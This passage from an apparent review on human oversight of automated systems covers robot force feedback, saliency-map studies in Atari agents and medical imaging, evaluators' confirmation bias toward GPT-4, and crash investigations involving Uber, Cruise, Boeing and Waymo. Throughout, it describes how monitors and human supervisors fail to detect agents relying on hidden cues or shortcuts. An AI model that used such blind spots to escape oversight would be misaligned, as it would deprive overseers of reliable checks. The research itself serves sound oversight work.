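In *HapticWorld*, Peng, Liang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a simulated robot. Their simulator predicts the torque at each joint, and the operator's controls can reproduce it as feedback. They trained policies on two sets of 50 demonstrations, one given with this feedback and one without, and tested the policies on a real robot. Both sets included the predicted torques as policy inputs.

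| Successes of the trained policy | Operator felt the force | Operator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a plug, standard policy | 17 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Inserting a plug, PACE | 29 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Opening a microwave | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Tipping a box upright | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Giving a policy force readings therefore does not make up for a demonstrator who could not feel the force. The plug results may understate the problem, because on the other four insertion tasks fewer than 30% of attempts without feedback succeeded, so the researchers could not collect enough successful demonstrations to train a policy. The simulator results may overstate it, because nothing stops an operator from pushing a virtual eraser too far into a virtual whiteboard. The simulator has no data on such movements, so its predictions deteriorate and spoil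 the demonstration.

A randomized study of surgeons supports the idea that people use more force when they cannot feel it. In *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024) had 29 novices stitch models and animal tissue with a surgical robot. All of them could see their work through a camera, but only some could feel the force they applied. Those who could feel it applied 1.96 newtons on average, compared with 2.53 for the others, and made half as many errors. The study did not involve patients, and the robot's manufacturer employed some of the researchers.

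A policy trained on good demonstrations can still fail if the recordings leave out force. In the DexForce study, people moved the robot's fingers by hand, so they could feel what they were doing. Policies trained to reproduce only the recorded finger positions almost never succeeded. When the researchers used the measured forces to set targets beyond those positions, as in the tabletop example, the average success rate was 76%.

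### Evaluators who cannot see the force

People who cannot see force may also misjudge a finished policy, though the evidence for this is less direct than the evidence that they give poor demonstrations.

*Tabero* (2026) observes that researchers typically judge general-purpose robot policies by success rate alone, and proposes reporting peak and average forces as well. Some recent studies do consider force, but they use different standards. *ForceLDM* (2026) counts a trial as successful only if the contact force stays below 25 newtons. *Contact Harness* (2026) reports peak force separately in its main comparison and sets a 50-newton limit in another test. An evaluator can also have force readings that the policy lacks. In *Brace Yourself* (2026), a wrist sensor measures how hard a humanoid robot presses on a wall, but the learned policies never receive the readings.

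Human judgments are the other common measure. For *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities made 612 comparisons among seven policies. In each comparison, the evaluator chose a task, ran two policies without knowing which they were, and gave each a progress score from 0 to 100. The evaluator then said which policy they preferred and why.

Preferences disagreed with the progress scores in 11% of comparisons, often because an evaluator gave two policies the same score but still preferred one. In the seven published examples, evaluators gave reasons such as faster movement, less hesitation and success at the first attempt. None mentioned how hard the robot gripped, but seven examples are too few to show how often evaluators considered it.

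Atreya and colleagues checked their rankings against average progress scores from 4,284 trials, in which evaluators scored all seven policies on every task. The rankings closely matched the scores. But the scores also came from people watching the robots, so this check could not reveal mistakes evaluators make because they cannot see force.

Evaluators are more likely to notice too little force than too much. According to a summary of their comments, one policy could not keep an eraser in contact with the board, which is a visible failure. Squeezing a sturdy cup too hard has no visible result. A firm grip therefore probably does better on both success rates and human preferences whenever a gentle one risks dropping something, just as the supervisor in the earlier theoretical example favored the policy that crushed cups.

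This is still an inference. Sarusi measured a difference in grip that the success rate did not reflect, and Ujitoko and Kawabe measured how easily a fake tremor misleads viewers, but neither study asked people to evaluate robot policies. The effect on demonstrations, however, was measured directly, since the plug and simulator experiments changed only whether the operator could feel the force. An equally direct test for evaluators would show people pairs of clips of Sarusi's two policies, with force readings added to half of the pairs, to see whether the readings changed their preferences.

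In the surgical training trial *Robotic hepaticojejunostomy training in novices using robotic simulation and dry-lab suturing (ROSIM)*, blinded raters graded trainees' gentleness from video while a sensor recorded the force. Comparing the grades with the sensor readings would show how accurately trained observers can judge force by eye.

### Testing torque-using policies in simulation

Developers can also evaluate a policy in a simulator, where excessive force damages nothing. Some recent simulators are neural networks that predict the next camera image from earlier images and the robot's commands. A policy that uses torque cannot run properly in a simulator that predicts only images, because it needs torque readings as input. Replacing the missing readings with zeros would test the policy as if its torque sensor were broken.

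Peng and colleagues had HapticWorld predict eight torques with each image, one for each of the arm's seven joints and one for the gripper. The predictions rely on the positions the robot was told to reach, because the positions it actually reached barely change when an eraser presses harder on a whiteboard. The researchers trained a separate model for each task on 500 recordings of about 20 seconds each. The typical error was 3.5% to 4.8% of a joint's peak torque.

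To check the simulator, two torque-using policies for each of the three tasks each ran 20 times in simulation and 20 times on the real robot. For the microwave and the whiteboard, each policy's successes in simulation and on the real robot differed by at most one. For the box, both policies succeeded 14 times in simulation, but 17 and 16 times on the real robot.

The agreement is good, but every policy compared succeeded at least 16 times on the real robot, so the result does not show that the simulator would identify a bad one. The policies trained without felt torque succeeded only 5 to 14 times, so including them would have tested the simulator more rigorously.

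The criteria for success were also visual: a door open to at least 45 degrees, a board with no visible marks and an upright box, so a policy that used far too much force could still have passed. Evaluators could use the predicted torques to set a limit on force, but the simulator runs at 10 steps a second and does not accurately reproduce impacts or sudden slips, which may be when a robot is most likely to break something.

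## Studies of people judging agents with and without a view of their cues

In similar experiments with other agents, researchers showed people the same decisions with and without information about the cues behind them. The agents played video games or diagnosed lung disease, and the information was usually a saliency map.

### The hint pixel experiment

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, built agents that played Atari games well by relying on hints. They trained new agents to predict a strong "expert" agent's moves from the picture on the screen. For some agents, they added a few pixels at the top of each frame whose brightness revealed the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random values in those pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself. By the end of training, all the agents scored at least as well as human players,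 and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

To find out which parts of the screen an agent used, they blurred one small part at a time and measured how much its decision changed:

1. Record the score that the network gives each possible move for the current frame.
2. Blur a small patch of the frame, most strongly at its center.
3. Give the network the blurred frame and record the new scores.
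4. Square the change in each move's score, add up the squares and halve the total. This is the patch's saliency.
5. Repeat for patches centered on every fifth pixel, and color the frame according to the results.

Suppose a network scores "left" at 3 and "right" at 1. If blurring the hint pixels changes the scores to 1 and 1, the hints have a saliency of 2² / 2 = 2. If blurring the ball changes the scores only to 2.8 and 1.2, its saliency is 0.04. The map would show bright hint pixels and a nearly uncolored ball. Greydanus and colleagues used a blur because covering a patch with a gray square would add edges and colors that the network might respond to.

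One Pong agent seemed to lure its opponent to the bottom of the screen before aiming at the top. Its saliency map showed that it responded to little except its own paddle as the ball approached. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that beat this predictable opponent. But the saliency method blurs only the current frame, and these agents also remember earlier ones, so the agent might also have been tracking the ball from memory. Playing the agent against a different opponent would have been a more direct test.

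The saliency maps of the hint-reading and control agents clearly differed in all three games tested. The researchers then showed 31 students clips of one hint-reading agent and one control agent playing Breakout. The students answered questions, watched the same clips with saliency maps added, and answered again.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Plain videos | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
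| Control agent | 35.5% (11 students) | 58.1% (18) |
| Agent that read the hints | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

The maps seem to have helped, but the improvement was a net gain of only seven students. Chance would produce such a lopsided result less than 2% of the time if seven students switched to the control agent and none switched away, but about 7% of the time if nine switched to it and two switched away. No group watched the plain videos twice, so some students may have changed their minds simply because they had a second look.

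With the maps, 21 students recognized that the first agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. Only 18 chose the control agent as more robust, so at least three identified the cue without drawing that conclusion. The cue was unusually easy to identify because the researchers had put it in plain view, away from the action. If the hint had been a slight change in the shade of the ball, the map would have highlighted the ball, which people expect a good player to watch.

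### Clinicians advised by a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in 2023, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

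Clinicians judged the first two cases without AI advice, and 73.0% of these judgments were correct. For the next six cases, they saw a model's predictions. Three cases used a standard model, and three used one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw saliency maps. The biased model's maps highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as bones whose low density indicated the patient's age.

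| Change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points | Predictions only | Predictions with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The maps reduced the accuracy loss from the biased model by about 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI. Without maps, accuracy fell mainly because clinicians accepted diagnoses that patients did not have, and the maps did little to prevent this.

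Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the biased model's maps to be obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice. The study was an online survey of relatively young clinicians, and specialists such as radiologists might have understood the maps better. But hospital clinicians are among the people who would receive such advice in practice.

The students compared two agents side by side, and the researchers asked them directly which strategy was more robust. The clinicians, by contrast, had to diagnose a patient, and judging the model was only a means to that end.

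It also matters whether people know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), researchers warned some practitioners, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals. The paper concludes that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on a visible spurious signal if the user already knows about that signal, but that the methods tested could not reliably reveal unknown ones. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score explanation methods on how well they detect unknown spurious signals, and argues that some may succeed. A high score would still not guarantee that people notice the signal, since Jabbour's clinicians followed a model whose maps pointed at bones.

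### Whether saliency maps locate disease

Saliency maps in everyday use are often harder to interpret than the ones in that experiment. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility (how well it fits clinical expectations) and its faithfulness (how well it reflects what the model computed). If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful map should look implausible and give the clinician a chance to notice the problem, while a plausible but unfaithful map would hide it.

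Researchers commonly test plausibility by checking whether a saliency map's most highlighted point falls inside the area that radiologists marked as diseased. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* summarizes a comparison of seven saliency methods on chest X-rays. One group of radiologists outlined the correct areas, and a second group marked the same X-rays as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM, a widely used method that traces a prediction back to the network's last image-processing layer, generally did best, but its hit rate was 29.4% lower than the radiologists' on average and 65.9% lower for lung lesions. The maps did worst on findings that were small or had complex shapes.

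A network's predictions can also be accurate when its maps are poor. In the same comparison, the network detected medical devices such as tubes with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's peak fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found a similar gap using two networks trained at a different hospital. On 520 findings from Stanford, the saliency map's peak fell in the right area 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Coarse maps may be part of the reason, since the convolutional network's map divides an X-ray into a 10 by 10 grid and a small nodule can occupy a fraction of one square.

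A misplaced peak has at least two possible explanations. The map may misrepresent the network, or the network may be using something other than the disease. The 2026 review describes an experiment in which several saliency methods produced similar maps even after researchers randomized the network's learned parameters. Those maps evidently reflected edges and textures more than anything the network had learned. Chapagai and colleagues ran a similar check, and their Grad-CAM maps did change when they randomized parts of the networks. Their maps therefore depended at least partly on the networks' parameters, but the check does not show that the maps were fully faithful.

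### Whether an odd map signals an error

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether maps could warn of individual mistakes. For each map, they divided the share of highlighting that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A map scores 1.6 if 80% of its highlighting falls on a chest that fills half the image, and 1 if its highlighting is spread evenly over the image. They then compared the scores for diseases a network had flagged correctly with the scores for those it had flagged incorrectly.

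The convolutional network's median scores were between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three test sites, whether the flags were right or wrong. The table shows the AUC for telling correct flags from incorrect ones. The second row uses the network's confidence, measured by how far its output was above the threshold for flagging a disease.

| | Training hospital | Stanford | Two hospitals in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
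| Map's concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Confidence helped modestly in identifying errors at every site, but the maps helped only in Hanoi, where 56.6% of the network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half of those flags reduced this to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the most chest-centered maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting flags by their maps increased the share that were wrong from 63.6% to 64.8%.

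Combining the two measures did not help either. Among flags of similar confidence at the training hospital, those with chest-centered maps were slightly more often wrong, so an error detector calibrated there counted such maps as weak evidence of error. In Hanoi, flags with these maps were more often right, and adding the maps made the detector worse. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to differences between the hospitals in which diseases the network flagged and how often each disease's flags were wrong. A hospital could not have predicted the reversal without labeled cases of its own.

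They attribute the generally weak results to confident false alarms coming from strong apparent evidence of disease, which lies in the chest just as real evidence does. The measure would also miss shortcuts that lie within the chest, as a chest drain may. A radiologist looking at the map might notice the drain, or see that the highlighting was on the wrong lung, but the study had no human readers to test this. Errors in the training hospital's labels, which software had extracted from reports, may also have weakened the results there.

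### How clinicians respond to explanations

Clinicians may want explanations that do not protect them from trusting false diagnoses. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis. The physicians gave the highest ratings to a written report combined with a box drawn around the finding. Yet across all the explanation types tested, 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses. That figure alone does not show whether the explanations increased or reduced misplaced trust, because some physicians might have trusted the same diagnoses without them.

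In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classifying blood cells agreed with incorrect predictions in 12 of 30 responses, even though they could see the model's uncertainty scores. Explaining the reasons for the uncertainty raised their confidence in correct predictions and lowered it for mistakes that the model had marked as uncertain. The study does not report the same benefit for mistakes that the model made confidently, which are the ones clinicians most need help with because the uncertainty score gives no warning.

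Explanations can also reduce trust. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists examined a model for diagnosing a muscle disease. They complained that its saliency maps were too broad, highlighted the wrong areas and only partly covered the relevant ones. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. Distrust is a reasonable response to poor maps, but it could lead a hospital to reject an accurate model because the maps represent it badly.

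The effect may depend on the type of explanation and on who receives it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to AI advice when explanations pointed to features of the image than when they compared it with typical examples. Greater receptiveness helps only when the advice is right. The paper also cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experts. Less experienced clinicians may also be the least able to recognize a bad explanation, although this finding does not show whether they are.

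### Evaluators who expect the AI to be right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how evaluators judge an AI system they believe is usually right. They asked 106 freelancers 48 difficult two-choice questions each, about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final one.

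On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, though the increase was smaller when it was wrong. Participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer showed the same pattern. Final accuracy was 74%, while accepting every GPT-4 answer would have given 75%. A group that also received research suggestions written by GPT-4 did no better, at 73%.

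One of the Lojban questions shows how research can increase confidence without providing useful evidence. Participants had to choose between two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. Both translations began with the same words, which GPT-4 interpreted as "At the funeral, I". One of its research suggestions was to check that interpretation. A participant who did so would have confirmed part of GPT-4's reasoning but learned nothing about which translation was correct.

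Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports what one already believes. But the questions were hard, and some online sources may have misled both GPT-4 and the participants. The study did not randomly assign anyone to answer without seeing GPT-4's answer, but a separate group of ten people worked without it and was 73% accurate. Two of them outperformed all 106 participants in the main experiment, though the group is too small to show that seeing GPT-4's answer made the others less accurate.

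In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues had some participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but these participants did better on the questions that the AI had initially answered wrongly. Participants who correctly rejected the AI's initial answer had often got it to contradict itself by asking questions in different ways, which resembles how Pfungst varied the conditions. This method would be less effective against a system that was consistently wrong or able to keep a false account consistent.

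These evaluators lacked expertise, but they could read everything they were shown. A radiologist who believes that a network detects patterns invisible to people may find it even harder to reject a strange prediction, because the radiologist can attribute it to those patterns. None of these experiments tested that directly.

### When showing a cue helps

A view of an agent's cues can reveal a mistake only if the view looks different when the agent is wrong. The hint pixels met this condition, because blurring them should have affected an agent much less if it ignored them. Maps centered on the chest mostly failed to meet it. About 43% of the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi were correct, and over 97% of its flags, right or wrong, came with maps that favored the chest at least slightly. A doctor who checked only that the network had "looked at" the chest should not have been reassured,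 because the chance that the flag was correct was still about 43%.

Developers can check for such a difference without human participants by comparing explanations of correct and incorrect decisions. They need to do this where the system will operate, because of the reversal between hospitals. They also need to test people, who may not act on a difference they can see, as Jabbour's experiment showed. These tests should measure what people do when the agent is wrong, since asking whether they like or trust an explanation is a poor substitute.

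Some robot studies already use suitable tasks. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) compared two configurations of a robot's head by having participants watch the robot carry out their requests and say "stop" if they noticed it making a mistake. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) measures how well people can predict a robot's behavior in new environments after seeing demonstrations that include deliberately poor behavior. The stopping task is closer to supervising a policy in use, while the prediction task is closer to what a supervisor needs when approving one.

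Software could also monitor the agent for failures. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) breaks a policy's internal activity into separate features and links them to the robot's position, movement and surroundings. Changes in these features helped detect failures in simulation and on a physical robot. A supervisor could then respond to an alarm without noticing an unusual pattern themselves, though the alarm would need the same testing at each new site as the saliency maps did.

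A simple force display would probably let a supervisor tell Sarusi's two cup-holding policies apart, since one usually gripped about twice as hard as the other.

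## Accident investigations of automated vehicles and aircraft

A gauge can show grip force, but the lidar on a self-driving car takes hundreds of thousands of measurements a second. Software has to condense them before a person can use them, so the supervisor depends on what the software keeps.

### From laser pulses to labeled boxes

The laser pulse that a lidar unit times travels to an object and back, so

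distance = speed of light × time / 2

An object 100 meters away returns the pulse after about two thirds of a microsecond. The distance and the direction of the beam fix one point in space. The unit repeats this all around the car to build a point cloud, which traces the shapes of nearby objects but does not identify them.

Driving software typically turns the cloud into objects in four steps, though a neural network may merge some of them:

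1. Set aside the points that belong to the road surface and group the rest into clusters.
2. Fit a box around each cluster and give it a label, such as vehicle or pedestrian, often with help from cameras and radar.
3. Match each box to one from earlier scans to work out its speed and heading.
4. Predict where the object will go next.

A supervisor's screen may show a labeled box and perhaps a line for the predicted path. Unless the designers add more detail, the box looks the same whether it is based on 500 sensor points or five, and whether the software gave its label a probability of 95% or 40%. It also does not show whether the label was different half a second earlier. The screen may omit points that never formed a box, and it does not mark places the sensors cannot reach, such as the ground under the bumper.

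### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs and a camera facing the operator. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

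| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | – | Looks down toward a phone |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down, no alert |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Looking down, no alert |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object, either stationary or traveling along the next lane | Looking down, no alert |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, first stationary, then traveling along the next lane | Looking down, no alert |
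| 1.5 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane | Looking down, no alert |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, collision imminent | Looking down, no alert |
| 1.0 | – | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Collision still imminent, gradual slowdown planned | Hears an alarm |
| 0.02 | – | Starts to steer |

Each time the perception software changed its label for the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to detect that she was moving across the road, so it either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never labeled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

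Uber's rules for emergencies made this worse. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software delayed braking for one second, without telling the operator, because Uber was worried about false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software did not use it to reduce the impact speed. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

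The operator's tablet showed the route and the car's movement but not the system's changing labels for the woman. The operator could still have seen the woman directly, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. Investigators who visited the site at night could see much farther than the car's camera had. The woman appears in the video only about two seconds before impact, so anyone judging from it alone would have excused the operator too readily.

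The operator was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. An earlier alarm might have helped, but a screen full of labels would not have, because the operator was looking at a phone. The investigators ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors. They named inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the in-car video. People tend to monitor a system less well the less often it fails, and this operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

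Even an attentive operator who saw the woman would have had to guess whether the car was about to brake by itself, because Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. A view of the labels, or simply a sign that the software planned no response, could have helped.

### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

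Exponent found that the car dragged the pedestrian because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. To locate an impact, the software used the positions of objects just before contact. At that moment the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar, which could detect only a raised leg pointing toward the next lane. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map put the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so it moved again after standing still for less than a tenth of a second.

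A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout the dragging. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because of a mismatch in wheel rotation, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The mismatch, which no bystander could have measured, thus limited the harm, but it did not indicate that a person was under the car.

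Unlike the operator in Tempe, the human supervisors had no chance to intervene. They were remote assistance workers in Arizona who connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had started moving again after 1.83 seconds. One reported seeing the pedestrian on the hood and hearing the bumps, and another reported seeing that the car was already pulling over. These accounts come from Cruise's interview notes, as neither worker spoke to Quinn Emanuel. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for the workers. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

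It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian at all. It had tracked both her and the Nissan on paths consistent with a collision, but its software did not predict that they might collide. Exponent calculated that, to avoid hitting her, the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed in its lane, but it did so only 0.25 seconds before. Exponent thought the car's collision with her might have been unavoidable, while Koopman emphasizes that an immediate response would have prevented it.

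Information also failed to reach people who had more time. Three minutes after the crash, the car sent a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. The crisis team learned of the dragging about six hours later, when an engineer worked it out from the remote assistance data. Koopman found no record of a proper handover from the remote workers and no mention of crisis response training.

The next day, Cruise employees set out to show regulators a 45-second video with nine camera views, one of which showed the dragging. They did not point it out, and poor internet connections interrupted several of the showings. One executive who presented the video to the mayor's office later said that even she had not noticed the dragging, though it was in plain view, like the gorilla in the lung scans. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

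### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The flight software in the two 737 MAX crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed rules written by Boeing engineers, so nobody had to work out which cues it had learned from training data. Even so, the pilots were supervising a system that acted on a measurement they did not know it was using.

The measurement was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too steep, the wing loses lift, and MCAS was designed to push the nose down before that happened. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). A false reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down when the angle was safe. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018,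 killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157.

The Indonesian investigation of the first crash found that the software had no check on its single input. It also found that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed was not working, so they had no warning to act on. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes that the missing alert also left flight crews unable to document the miscalibrated sensor. Training was inadequate too, because Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to a malfunction was consistent with industry guidelines but wrong.

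People disagree about how much weight each failure deserves. Boeing has said the alert was not essential to flying the aircraft. Writing as a pilot in *case study lion air 610*, Albright (2019) worries that blaming the design will obscure the need for better training.

A working alert would have helped only partly. If one sensor reads 5 degrees and the other 25, a pilot knows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust, and has to work it out in a diving aircraft, with less time than people have when they diagnose sensor faults in a laboratory. The alert also would not have shown what MCAS was doing with the reading. World of Aviation reports that Boeing changed MCAS to compare the two sensors itself. This leaves the pilot less to diagnose.

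### Two cases from 2026

In March 2026, the NTSB completed an investigation of two fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode ran into stationary vehicles at highway speed. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away, and the systems meant to detect distracted drivers missed glances off the road, according to CNN (2026).

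The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash on alcohol, probable phone use and overreliance on the automation. The car was also traveling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, which Ford's design permitted. A stopped car is easy to see, so the Mustang's sensor data would probably have done little to help a driver who was intoxicated and likely looking at a phone.

The second case involved no crash. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended, according to preliminary findings by the NTSB. The software had put its uncertainty into plain English, and the supervisor made the error. The exchange alone does not show whether the agent had a poor view of the bus or overlooked the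 signals.

Austin's school district has reported several such incidents. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) describes a federal inquiry into whether a 2025 software recall solved the problem. Changing the car's software would not by itself prevent remote agents from giving wrong answers.

### What automated vehicles must record

Recording rules differ by jurisdiction and mostly do not cover what the software perceived. US federal rules on event data recorders, written for ordinary cars, specify data such as speed and braking in the seconds before a crash, but they apply only if a manufacturer chooses to fit a recorder. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has also required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. These reports can omit crucial facts. Cruise's first report did not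 mention that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian. In its 2026 recommendations on partial automation, the NTSB called for crash data recording requirements.

California law goes further, requiring autonomous vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That would cover the whole sequence in Tempe, but a recorder that stored only the required data would have missed the dragging in San Francisco, which came after the impact.

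United Nations Regulation 157, which many countries apply to automated lane-keeping systems, requires a log of when the system was switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, was overridden or began an emergency maneuver. Investigators can use the log to determine whether the driver or the system was in control, but it does not have to record how the software classified a pedestrian.

None of these rules requires a copy of what was on the supervisor's screen. The Tempe timeline is so detailed because Uber gave investigators much more data than such rules require companies to keep, including the labels, the predicted paths, and video of everything the tablet displayed.

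### Limits of accident evidence

Investigators usually select cases because someone was hurt. There is no accident to investigate if an operator brakes in time or if the software makes the same mistake on an empty road. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If the software's labels had kept changing for several seconds on 1% of those trips, an alarm for unstable labels would have sounded on about 500 trips, and operators would probably have learned to ignore it. If this had happened on only one trip in 10,000, the alarm would have sounded about five times and been well worth having. Investigators cannot tell from the record of one fatal trip which rate is closer to the truth. They might have been able to tell from Uber's other logs, because operators who took control were asked to mark whether the situation had been hazardous.

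Cruise commissioned both reports on its crash while trying to regain regulators' trust, and Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the most favorable picture possible.

Hindsight also makes cues look more readable than they were. The changing labels stand out in a table made by people who already knew a pedestrian was there. The operator had no such table, and would have had a few seconds to interpret it. Developers can still use logs to correct the software and so protect people on later trips. After the crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, which removed that fault without requiring operators to read the labels.

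## Clinical trials and approval by outcome

Doctors often lack the kind of knowledge that Uber's engineers got from their logs. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody fully understands how lithium steadies mood in people with bipolar disorder. Doctors use both drugs because patients who take them do better.

### Accuracy or explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses examples like these to argue that a diagnostic system needs proof of accuracy more than an explanation. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a doctor who insists on a plausible mechanism may reject effective treatments and keep ineffective ones. London would still require developers to validate a system for a specific task, and users to keep to that task.

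Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar position in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), but they start from the weaknesses of explanations. A saliency map marks the area that influenced a network's output but does not show whether that influence was justified, so viewers rely on their own guesses. They accept that such tools can help developers audit a model, but they recommend thorough validation as the basis for trusting its diagnoses.

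Rudin (2019) replies to this kind of argument in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. Rudin agrees that explanations added afterwards are unreliable, since an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself. Rudin instead proposes models that people can read from the start, such as a points score or a short list of rules. In one example, a few rules based on age, sex and past offenses predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use. A supervisor can also see when someone has mistyped an input to such a model, or when a rule doesn't suit the case. Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists.

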